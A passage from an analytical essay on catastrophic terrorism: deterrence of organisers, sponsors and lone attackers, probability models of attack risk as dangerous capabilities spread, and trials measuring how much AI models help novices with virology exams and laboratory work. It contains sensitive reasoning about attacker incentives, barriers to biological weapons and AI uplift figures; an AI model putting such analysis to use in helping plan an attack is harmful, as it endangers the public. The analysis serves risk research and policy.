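The bomber's calculation may matter less than that of the organisers, who usually plan to live. The political scientist Robert Pape is the best-known defender of the view that organisers calculate. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), he compiled a list of 187 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001. He pointed out that the group responsible for the most, the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, was Marxist-Leninist, so religious fanaticism could not be the general explanation. According to the Chicago Maroon, his university's student newspaper, Pape concluded that nearly all suicide campaigns try to make democracies withdraw their forces from land the attackers consider their homeland.

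Pape also wrote that many terrorists accept their own death, and that therefore no threat, of punishment or anything else, can deter them. This is hard to reconcile with his theory that organisers use suicide attacks because the attacks win concessions. If that theory is right, a government that convincingly refused concessions would give organisers a reason to stop. Trager and Zagorcheva use Pape's findings as evidence that terrorist groups choose their methods for results.

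Pape's statistics support less than he claimed. *Design, inference, and the strategic logic of suicide terrorism* (2008) points out that his data include only cases in which groups used suicide attacks. Even if most of these groups faced occupation, it may have been just as common among groups that did not use suicide attacks. To tell whether occupation makes such attacks more likely, Pape would have needed to compare the groups in his data with ones that faced occupation and did not use suicide attacks.

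Eli Berman and David Laitin explained the attacks differently. They argued that groups turn to suicide attacks when targets are too well defended for ordinary ones. They also argued that the groups best at organising suicide attacks demand sacrifices from their members and provide for them in return, which keeps out people likely to defect. If they are right, stronger defences may sometimes lead an organisation to use suicide attackers rather than give up. But the organisers in their account still weigh losses against results, so under both explanations there is someone who might be deterred.

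### What is left to threaten

Sceptics generally give three reasons why deterrence cannot work on terrorists: terrorists are irrational, they are ready to die, and they have no "return address" against which a state could retaliate. Trager and Zagorcheva reply to the first that deterrence needs only some sensitivity to gains and losses, which terrorist groups show when they rank their goals and cooperate with ideological enemies. They reply to the other two that a state can threaten a cause even when it cannot find or frighten the people who fight for it.

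Many groups with worldwide enemies care most about a local struggle. A state powerful enough to tip the balance in that struggle can promise to stay out of it as long as the group does not help more dangerous organisations. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend this approach for the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments had accommodated some of its political goals, and could withdraw these concessions if the group worked with al-Qaeda or its Southeast Asian ally Jemaah Islamiyah. Members who were willing to die for their cause had all the more reason to protect those gains.

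This kind of deterrence is a bargain, and the threat works only if the group believes it will be better off holding back. Davis and Jenkins saw a problem for American policy, because al-Qaeda knew the United States was trying to eradicate it. A group that expects to be destroyed whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. There must also be some outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that deterrence is impossible if the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed. A government and an omnicidal actor cannot reach such a bargain, because no number of survivors is acceptable to both.

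An attacker's reputation also outlasts him. Sin credits Wilner with the idea of *deterrence by delegitimisation*, which aims to discredit violence among people whose approval the group needs. According to Davis and Jenkins, a would-be martyr's decision rests on believing that the act is righteous, that the future is intolerable without it, that heaven will reward it, and that loved ones will benefit or at least not suffer too much. A respected cleric might weaken the belief in the act's righteousness or its heavenly reward where a soldier could not. In 2007 Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, an early ideologue of al-Qaeda, turned against its violence, and its deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote a treatise in reply, which suggests that such criticism did damage.

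An attacker's belief about what will happen to his loved ones can also be influenced, but doing so is morally harder. Some Palestinian bombers died expecting, correctly, that their families would receive money and honour. Stopping the payments removes a reward for killing without punishing anyone. Davis and Jenkins also list pressing governments to withhold privileges from attackers' families, which comes close to punishing people for what a relative did. Such a threat might also fail, since someone convinced that God will look after his family may not believe that anyone else can harm it.

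### Deterring sponsors and helpers

Davis and Jenkins treat al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, recruiters, foot soldiers, preachers and sympathisers. Most of these people have something to lose. A wealthy donor with a comfortable life at home may fear prison or disgrace even if the bomber he pays for fears nothing. In the rule, the donor's L is large, and a government can raise his q by investigating the funding.

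Threats also work better early in a plot. Planning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 began in Hamburg as early as 1996, and the plotters spent the next five years arranging money, visas, housing and flying lessons. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that each stage was an opportunity for deterrence, and that the penalty can be milder at the beginning because success is still uncertain. Suppose a plot with V at 100 and a cost of 4 has a 5 per cent chance of success when a helper is first asked to join. The sum before any punishment is 5 − 4 = 1, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 11 is enough to deter the helper. By the last morning, the chance of success might be 60 per cent and the remaining cost only 1. The sum is then 60 − 1 = 59, so even a certain loss of 50 would not change the decision.

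Catching more people seems to deter terrorism more than punishing them harder. Sin cites a 2023 study by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues which, according to its title, found that arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not. The prospect of arrest or a long sentence may not be much of a threat to someone who expects to die, but an arrest during the preparations still ends the plan.

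States that support terrorists usually have even more to lose than donors. Matthew Bunn said in testimony published on openparliament.ca that he would worry less if only groups with strong state support could attempt nuclear terrorism, because others could deter the supporting state. Sin gives the example of the United States threatening to hold Iran responsible for an attack by Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement Iran supports, expecting that Iran would then restrain the group. Trager and Zagorcheva think such threats work best against support for very large attacks, because a sponsor can expect retaliation in proportion to the harm.

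Davis and Jenkins wanted to go further by threatening any state that even tolerated terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and by accepting weaker evidence of guilt. The invasion of Iraq the following year showed the danger of that proposal, because a government that accepts weaker evidence may attack the wrong country. The threat also achieves little against a state too weak to control its own territory. Deterring sponsors depends on governments that value their survival and can act to protect it. Mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal for states to restrain one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends on the same condition.

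### An attacker with nobody behind him

Nearly all this advice assumes that the threat comes from an organisation. Davis and Jenkins acknowledge that some terrorist leaders value nothing that others could easily identify and threaten, and they recommend influencing the people around those leaders. A lone attacker may have no such people. He has no sponsor to bomb, no donor to arrest and no territory to lose. The evidence that terrorists respond to incentives is also mainly about groups, and Trager and Zagorcheva explicitly do not extend it to every individual.

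Some loners still care about something, such as their mother or how people will remember them. The Columbine killers wanted a spectacular attack and an audience for it, so the prospect of an obscure failure might have deterred them even though death did not. Others act for a cause, and writers they admire might dissuade them. But a government can rarely use any of this, because it usually doesn't know that the person exists. It can't threaten what he loves or offer him a settlement, and can only send general messages that he may not notice.

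Delay may be more useful. Davis and Jenkins observe that people are inconsistent from day to day, and that someone who seems unbending now may be reachable later. They had members of terrorist organisations in mind, but this seems at least as likely to be true of a person in despair, whose wish to die may pass and who has no commander to hold him to a plan. If one step of an attack takes six months, he has six months to change his mind. Delay does much less to deter someone with a settled conviction that humanity ought not to exist.

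Even an attacker who works alone usually needs something from other people, such as equipment, materials, information or a place to work. A shopkeeper who might lose his licence is easier to deter than a customer who expects to die. Such a customer has little reason to fear being traced afterwards, but identity checks can still expose him while he is preparing. An AI system that took over an accomplice's part would leave one fewer person to deter.

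### Weapons that nobody can aim

Indifference to survival also changes which weapons make sense. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. One reason is that biological weapons are hard to make, and another is that they work poorly as weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating his own side first would probably give the plan away. For almost any practical aim, a gun, a bomb, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and easier to control.

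Davis and Jenkins proposed using this weakness as a deterrent by persuading people in the Middle East that a contagious disease released in the United States would travel back and kill huge numbers there, because the region had poorer medical care. The proposal was controversial even within their research team, but it has an advantage over ordinary punishment. Nobody needs to identify the attacker or decide to retaliate, because the attack itself would harm his own side.

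The rule can represent this as a reduction in V. Suppose an attacker values the damage an uncontrollable weapon would do to his enemies at 300, but the deaths among his own people at −400. Success is then worth −100 to him, and he would refuse the weapon even if it were free and certain to work. This may deter even a suicide bomber who gives no weight to his own life, because he still cares about the people he is dying for. The deterrent disappears only when the attacker is also indifferent to everyone the weapon might reach, or wants them dead, in which case V is 300 or more.

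That makes the weapon an option for him, but he may still not choose it. If we also subtracted 4 for the attempt and gave it a 2 per cent chance of success, its sum would be 6 − 4 = 2. The ordinary attack in the earlier example gave an indifferent attacker 6, so he would switch only if the uncontrollable weapon's chance of success rose above about 3.3 per cent. Difficulty is thus the main thing keeping such a person away from these weapons, whereas an ordinary movement has a strong reason to avoid them even when they are easy to make. Olvera notes that AI is also making bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so improvements in AI do not necessarily make attackers more likely to choose biological weapons. But she warns that new kinds of actors could emerge, for example if large economic changes left many more people deeply disaffected.

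The fear of losing sympathy worked in a similar way for nuclear weapons. Péczeli, in *How do non-state entities taking actions in a crisis or conflict*, writes that American intelligence agencies once thought nuclear terrorism unlikely because such indiscriminate destruction would turn the public against the terrorists. Most people accepted this argument until the 1990s, when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda seemed to want mass casualties. Cold War scholars also worried that a third party might trick the superpowers into fighting each other. Many doubted that anyone would try, because the plotters could expect severe retaliation if they were discovered. Péczeli points out that the threat of retaliation would not restrain a non-state actor that preferred chaos and did not fear for its own survival.

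Someone who does not expect to survive also needs no escape route. This reduces the resources an attack requires and lets him choose targets he could not escape from.

### What indifference costs the attacker

Being ready to die also has practical disadvantages. An attacker who dies cannot try again. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of success who survives to try five times has about a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even if he learns nothing from his failures. An attacker who dies on the first attempt has only the 10 per cent chance, and he cannot use or pass on anything he learned about why the attack failed.

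An organisation can get round this by sending somebody else and studying what went wrong, so, as Trager and Zagorcheva note, deterring particular individuals weakens a group only when it has trouble replacing them. Suicide campaigns have often found replacements. Pape's figures, which Trager and Zagorcheva cite, show 41 suicide attacks in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 from 2000 to 2003. But those campaigns mostly promised a better future for a nation or a faith. A group that wanted everybody dead could not offer recruits a homeland, a career or a future for their children, and each person it approached might go to the police.

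A loner cannot send a replacement if his attack fails, which strengthens his preference for a proven weapon such as a rifle. He can still practise, because he expects to die only in the attack itself. But each failed trial takes time and money and gives neighbours, suppliers and the police another chance to notice him, as the foul-smelling mist over Aum's headquarters did two years before the subway attack.

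## How does wider access to dangerous AI change the odds?

If many people have the means to carry out an attack, even a very small chance that each will use them can add up to a large chance that somebody does. When a loner dies in a failed attack, a stranger with the same idea can still try, without knowing that the first attacker existed.

### Why a rare motive can matter

Let p be the chance that one person with access to some means of mass killing causes a catastrophe within a given period. The chance that he does not is 1 − p. If N people have access and act independently, the chance that all of them refrain or fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

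1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of catastrophes. If N × p is 0.1, the chance is about 9.5 per cent. If it is 1, the chance rises to 63 per cent, and if it is 5, to over 99 per cent.

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres imagines a future Earth of 10 billion people, 500 of whom have a button that would cause total destruction. Each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. Torres puts the chance that civilisation collapses within a decade at 99 per cent, which is correct (1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993). The size of the population doesn't affect the calculation. With 50 button-holders, the chance would be 39.5 per cent, and with five, 4.9 per cent.

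Few people with access to a dangerous capability would use it to cause a catastrophe deliberately, though any of them might cause one by accident. It is therefore easier to estimate the risk of deliberate attacks by counting only the people willing to attack, most of whom may never try. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 willing people have access. Each makes an attempt with probability 0.001 a year, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, so each person has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Over ten years the group has 10,000 such chances, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5 per cent.

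| Willing people with access | Chance that each makes an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 4.9% |

In the second row, an attacker still fails 19 times out of 20, but the ten-year risk is roughly four times that in the first row. Cutting access tenfold, as in the third row, more than reverses the increase. It would be hard to tell from experience which of the first two rows described the real world, because both have about one attempt a year and the chance that every attempt in a decade fails is 90 per cent in the first and 61 per cent in the second.

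### Attempts, success and severity

The formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A model in Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also takes account of their size:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Kempkey and her colleagues use it to consider three ways that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers might affect catastrophic terrorism as AI improves.

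| Route | Attempts | Success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters carry skills out of war zones | Unlikely to rise | Likely to rise, and highly likely as AI advances | Might rise |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely to rise | Likely to rise | Might rise |
| AI helps groups to work together | Might rise | Might rise | Might rise |

They have moderate confidence in the first two rows and the least confidence in the third, because AI has not yet helped groups cooperate in ways they couldn't before. Their evidence for the first route includes drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They add that human skill has spread this way so far, but knowledge of AI has not.

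The model does not quantify the danger. Its conclusions are only about whether a factor rises, so "likely to rise" could mean a 1 per cent increase or a tenfold one, and Kempkey and colleagues warn readers not to assume that the effects are large. All of the conclusions also depend on armed groups getting AI capable enough to matter, and the model does not forecast when that will happen.

The model still helps show where AI assistance would make a difference. Because the three factors multiply, doubling both the number of attempts and the chance of success quadruples the expected harm if severity stays the same. But a large rise in attempts adds little expected harm if nearly all of them fail. Kempkey and her colleagues expect AI to increase severity the least, because an attacker with a better plan still has to carry it out in the physical world.

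### How long would a civilisation last?

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos applied similar arithmetic to an astronomical puzzle. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and Sotos suggested that biotechnology may give too many of a civilisation's members the power to end it. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states with that power, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The chance that the civilisation survives for y years is

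(1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this equal to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

To gauge E on Earth, Sotos counted about 1.56 million names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. Nearly 180,000 of them appeared on five or more articles. He claimed only that these people formed a large pool of skill that some new invention might make dangerous, not that all of them could make a dangerous organism. If E rose to 10,000 and P were one in ten million, the median survival time would be about 700 years, but the chance of disaster would reach 1 per cent in ten years. Sotos also imagines hospitals employing a million people who write customised viruses to treat cancer. If those viruses could spread easily, keeping the ten-year risk to 1 per cent would require P to be below one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible "given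 human nature".

The count of authors gives some basis for estimating E, but P is a guess. If P were one in ten billion instead of one in ten million, the 700 years would become 700,000. The model also assumes that E and P never change and that the weapon never fails. Sotos shows that if E grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

The choice of endpoint also matters. Sotos built on a 2013 model by Cooper in which each of 10 billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing a disease that kills half of humanity. Cooper found that the population would take 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000. Taken at face value, those figures imply about a thousand attacks in the first year. For most of the 8,000 years, only a small remnant of humanity would be alive, long after recognisable civilisation had ended.

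The strict definition of E is the most useful part of the model for judging AI. Sotos counts only people who can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it on the necessary scale. He therefore puts E for nuclear weapons at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. By the same standard, an AI model that explains biology to a million people raises E only by the number of them who already had everything except the knowledge.

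### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal would have been enough.

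Bostrom imagines a world in which people could make nuclear weapons from common materials such as glass and metal. Szilard could have kept quiet about the discovery, but other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. Confiscating glass and metal would have been nearly hopeless because they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

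The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. He argues that states currently cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably stop states from doing harm, and people's motives vary widely. Some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them, and Bostrom calls them the *apocalyptic residual*. Many of them would be indifferent to their own survival, although someone might accept serious harm and still want to live.

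Bostrom argues that a weapon could be harder to make than his imaginary bomb and still devastate civilisation, if it did enough damage. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, because devastating civilisation would take hundreds of such teams. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions, one team would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

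Bostrom then considers how such a world could be protected. Secrecy might fail because other people can rediscover the information, and controlling the materials might fail because they may already be everywhere. Deterrence would fail against the apocalyptic residual even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. The remaining option is to stop people while they are preparing, which would require states to watch everybody. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which people wear cameras and microphones around their necks and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. One state that refused to take part could leave everyone else exposed, so the scheme would also need a global authority able to compel it.

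Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say that the world should build this surveillance system, and he accepts that it could entrench a tyranny. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers. But he is reluctant to wait for a clear threat, because the full system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.

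Bostrom's critics question both the danger and the remedy. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too much on governance. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as a blind draw from an urn. He would first map how technologies depend on one another, so that people could foresee dangerous ones and avoid them. He points out that a car mechanic can find a fault without monitoring every part all the time. The comparison slightly favours his case, because a mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed. Still, a partial map could show which steps are hard and therefore worth guarding.

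An attack that uses AI can also be easier to block than one that needs only glass and batteries, which weakens the case for watching everyone. Safeguards can stop some users of a model that stays on its provider's servers, and an attacker who needs a rare material must still get it from someone. Open-weight models are closer to Bostrom's scenario, but even they supply only part of what an attacker needs.

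### Does AI separate ability from restraint?

The models so far are based on the assumption that people who gain access are no more dangerous than those who already had it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that they would be more dangerous. He says that someone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career, whose discipline has given him a great deal to lose as well as the ability. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the skill and patience. If AI gives him a virologist's ability, he no longer has to go through the long training that tends to exclude people like him.

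Wider access to a dangerous ability can raise the odds of an attack in two ways. More people have the ability, and they may be less restrained than the specialists who had it before. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 specialists have the ability and one in ten million of them is willing to use it. On average there are 0.01 willing specialists, so there is probably none. If AI then gives the ability to 100 million people, of whom one in a million is willing, there will be about 100 willing people, a 10,000-fold increase. The larger number of people multiplies the total by 1,000, and their weaker restraint multiplies it by another ten. Even if specialists had been no more restrained than everyone else, the increase would have been 1,000-fold.

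It is hard to know how strong the link has been. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy", and the article adds that those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. But Bergen's well-educated jihadists are evidence against a strong link, as is Bruce Ivins, whom Amodei mentions as a rare exception. If difficulty has also held experts back, their restraint has protected us less than Amodei supposes, and AI might make them more dangerous too.

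Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that the people AI would help most might not use it for a biological attack. Such an attack is hard to aim, might infect the attacker, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of work, even with AI guiding every step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. Amodei replies that motives can change for no apparent reason, and that committed terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September have been very patient. He adds that even if a motive is extremely rare, it only has to appear once.

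For someone indifferent to his own survival, the need for patience is a more serious obstacle than the fear of infection, because advice does not supply perseverance. An AI system that did more of the work itself would require less of it. Amodei's last reply does not establish how likely an attack is, since a motive has to appear only once whether it leads to one attack in ten years or one in ten thousand. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the risk is serious across millions of people and a few years.

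### How many people would do it?

Nobody seems to have measured how many people are omnicidal. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no threat could deter, but he offers no data. Kallenborn and Ackerman expected only "a few" omnicidal people. In 2018, Torres sorted the agents who could destroy the world into kinds but did not count them. *Who shapes global risk* describes that work as an early attempt to catalogue such agents.

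If each willing person has access and the chances in the first row of the earlier table apply, the ten-year risk would be 0.08 per cent with eight willing people and 55 per cent with 8,000. A survey would not help much in choosing between these guesses, because saying that one would press a button is much easier than spending months trying to build one. Pentti Linkola, for example, said he would press one but attacked nobody.

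Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates many of the people who come to hate humanity, so a surveillance state might enlarge the group it was meant to control. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is believable, but a novel is not evidence of how common it is. Aum Shinrikyo, RISE and the Columbine killers all came from democracies, although we might know less about similar people in closed societies. Ćirković's objection does expose a weakness in Bostrom's calculation, which assumes that surveillance doesn't change the number of attackers.

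### When attempts are not independent

Would-be attackers learn from the same news and use the same tools. Bostrom notes that after one nuclear attack in his imaginary world, everybody would know such attacks were possible, and more people might try. When a company releases a model with weak safeguards, every user willing to attack gets the same opportunity at once, and they all lose it if the company fixes the weakness.

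In the example with 1,000 people and a 9.5 per cent risk, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an unnoticed obstacle makes the attack impossible for all of them, and a 10 per cent chance that the attack is ten times easier than we thought. The average number of catastrophes over ten years is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one falls to 6.3 per cent. However, if one attack succeeds, we learn that the obstacle does not exist and should expect more attacks to succeed.

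Sotos regards his survival times as a best case because letting P vary around its average would shorten them. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others. But if we are unsure how dangerous everyone is, the average chance of survival is higher than his formula gives, so his figures are not a lower limit on the risk.

A vaccine or a software fix lowers the chance of success for every attacker, including those nobody has identified. In the example, cutting that chance from 0.05 to 0.005 would help as much as cutting access tenfold. Defenders will have AI too, so attackers' chance of success need not rise as access spreads. Amodei is more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, where a disease spreads by itself while governments must detect it and then organise vaccination or treatment for huge numbers of people.

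### When does restricting access help?

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. That seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which a tenfold cut in access reduced the risk from 39 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The difference comes from what each calculation treats as unknown. Bostrom supposes that a weapon already exists which an average person could use to kill at least a million people. We do not know whether one user could kill a million, a billion or everyone, so we do not know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom treats each power of ten in that number as about equally likely. Halving the actual number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving makes a difference in 5 to 10 per cent of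 cases. In the other cases, there were already too few attackers to devastate civilisation, or there are still enough.

The earlier example assumes that success is rare but that a single success is a catastrophe. Halving the number of people with access nearly halves the chance of at least one catastrophe when the expected number is well below one, but hardly changes it when the expected number is far above one.

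| Expected catastrophes in ten years | Risk | Risk after shutting out nine in ten willing people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

No non-state actor has yet killed on anything like this scale, which suggests that the expected number of such attacks has been low, although a few decades without one is too little evidence to tell how low. While the number stays low, an imperfect control can still be worth having, and Bostrom's case for watching everyone is much weaker. Searching the whole population for one person in a million would also raise a great many false alarms. His case becomes stronger if a single attack could kill billions and the means are too common for any narrower control to restrict.

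These calculations support acting early. Shutting out nine in ten people willing to attack is most valuable before the expected number of catastrophes approaches one, and the developer of an open-weight model can do that only before releasing the weights. But we cannot use the calculations to estimate how long civilisation will last or how likely an attack is this decade, because nobody knows how many people are willing to attack or how likely they are to succeed.

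## How much can AI now help such an attacker?

Researchers can study only one unknown in those calculations by experiment, the attacker's chance of success. They cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes, such as exam questions or laboratory exercises that resemble part of the work. AI companies also publish judgements about their own models, and police and court records describe what a few attackers asked a chatbot before they died.

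### Questions about viruses

The Virology Capabilities Test is an exam on practical problems in virology lab work. Experts in the field wrote the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Candidates must pick every true statement from a list, so guessing rarely earns a mark.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave this exam and seven other sets of biology tasks to novices, meaning people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Novices who could search the internet but not use AI scored 5.1 per cent on the virology exam. Those who could also consult several AI models scored 27.7 per cent, while experts working without AI scored 22.2 per cent. The ranking was the same on an exam about human pathogens, but experts still scored higher than novices with AI on a molecular biology exam, by 32.5 per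 cent to 25.3.

Only ten novices, with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science, took the written exams, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts. Still, the gap between 5 and 28 per cent is large, and novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

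The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology exam, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. The models could produce many right answers that the novices either failed to elicit or did not trust. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. People who get used to relying on AI may therefore gain more from it, even if the models don't improve.

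AI helped novices on every set of tasks except one, a long design problem in virology. Novices with AI scored 53.4 per cent on it, and those with only the internet scored 58.2. Everyone had received the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other tasks may have come from finding and explaining published knowledge. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence.

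Zhang and colleagues argue that AI may be lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and *tacit knowledge* (know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down). They call AI's effect on physical laboratory work an urgent open question. A written exam is reasonable evidence about expertise but poor evidence about tacit knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model with one of the highest scores on a revised version of the virology exam. It likewise cautions that the exam does not directly assess whether anyone can carry out the work, or how much a model's help improves a user's results.

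### Work in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus.

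Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. Both groups had safety lessons and four hours of training in how to use AI, but no biology teaching. They received goals without instructions and had to work out which materials to ask for. The companies' safety filters were off, so the filters cannot explain the result. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

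Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, chance could easily have put either group ahead.

AI seems to have helped most with a core task that required careful, repeated handling over many days. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among participants who attended nearly every session. AI was less useful for a task that required choosing the right genetic material and ingredients, because the models often got these wrong. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but were no better at requesting the right ones.

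| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology exam | 5.1% | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Human pathogen exam | 10.4% | 41.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Design problem with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Laboratory task with repeated careful handling | 55.3% | 68.8% | Hong and colleagues |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Hong and colleagues |

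The exam and design figures are average scores, while the laboratory figures are the share of people who succeeded.

### Why good answers may not produce good results

Laboratory work takes physical skill as well as written knowledge, and a text conversation is a poor way to teach that skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to do each step by hand and what a healthy sample looks like.

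A novice may also be unable to use a good adviser well. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the exam questions in technical language, and that a trained scientist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. A beginner often can't do either. Two in five participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. But those who used AI most did no better on the handling task than those who used it least. Over the eight weeks, belief in AI's usefulness fell among participants who had it and rose among those who didn't.

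Exam questions also stand alone, whereas the steps of a procedure depend on one another. A beginner who got each step of a ten-step procedure right 80 per cent of the time would complete the whole procedure only 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). If an adviser raised his success at each step to 90 per cent, he would complete it 35 per cent of the time, so modest help at every step could greatly improve his chance of finishing.

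The trial only partly supports that worry. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model to pool the results, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. But their estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.3, no higher than for a single task. One explanation is that the hardest step stopped most people in both groups, and AI did little to help them past it.

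### How much can one trial rule out?

The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Before it began, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19 per cent of participants without AI and 40 per cent of those with it would complete the core sequence. Both groups did far worse, which left few successes to compare. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

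Participants also mostly used models from the first half of 2025, which are now out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the best current systems. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. An attacker might also have more than eight weeks, and more practice with AI than a four-hour course can give.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing. They did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts.

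In the invented example of 1,000 willing people whose attempts succeed one time in a hundred, the ten-year risk was 9.5 per cent. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise to about 13 per cent. At 2.62 times, it would rise to 23 per cent. An effect that looks modest in a laboratory would therefore matter a good deal if it applied to a whole attack and the starting risk were that high. But if nobody could complete the hardest step even with AI, the same help with the other steps would not raise the risk.

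### What developers say about their own models

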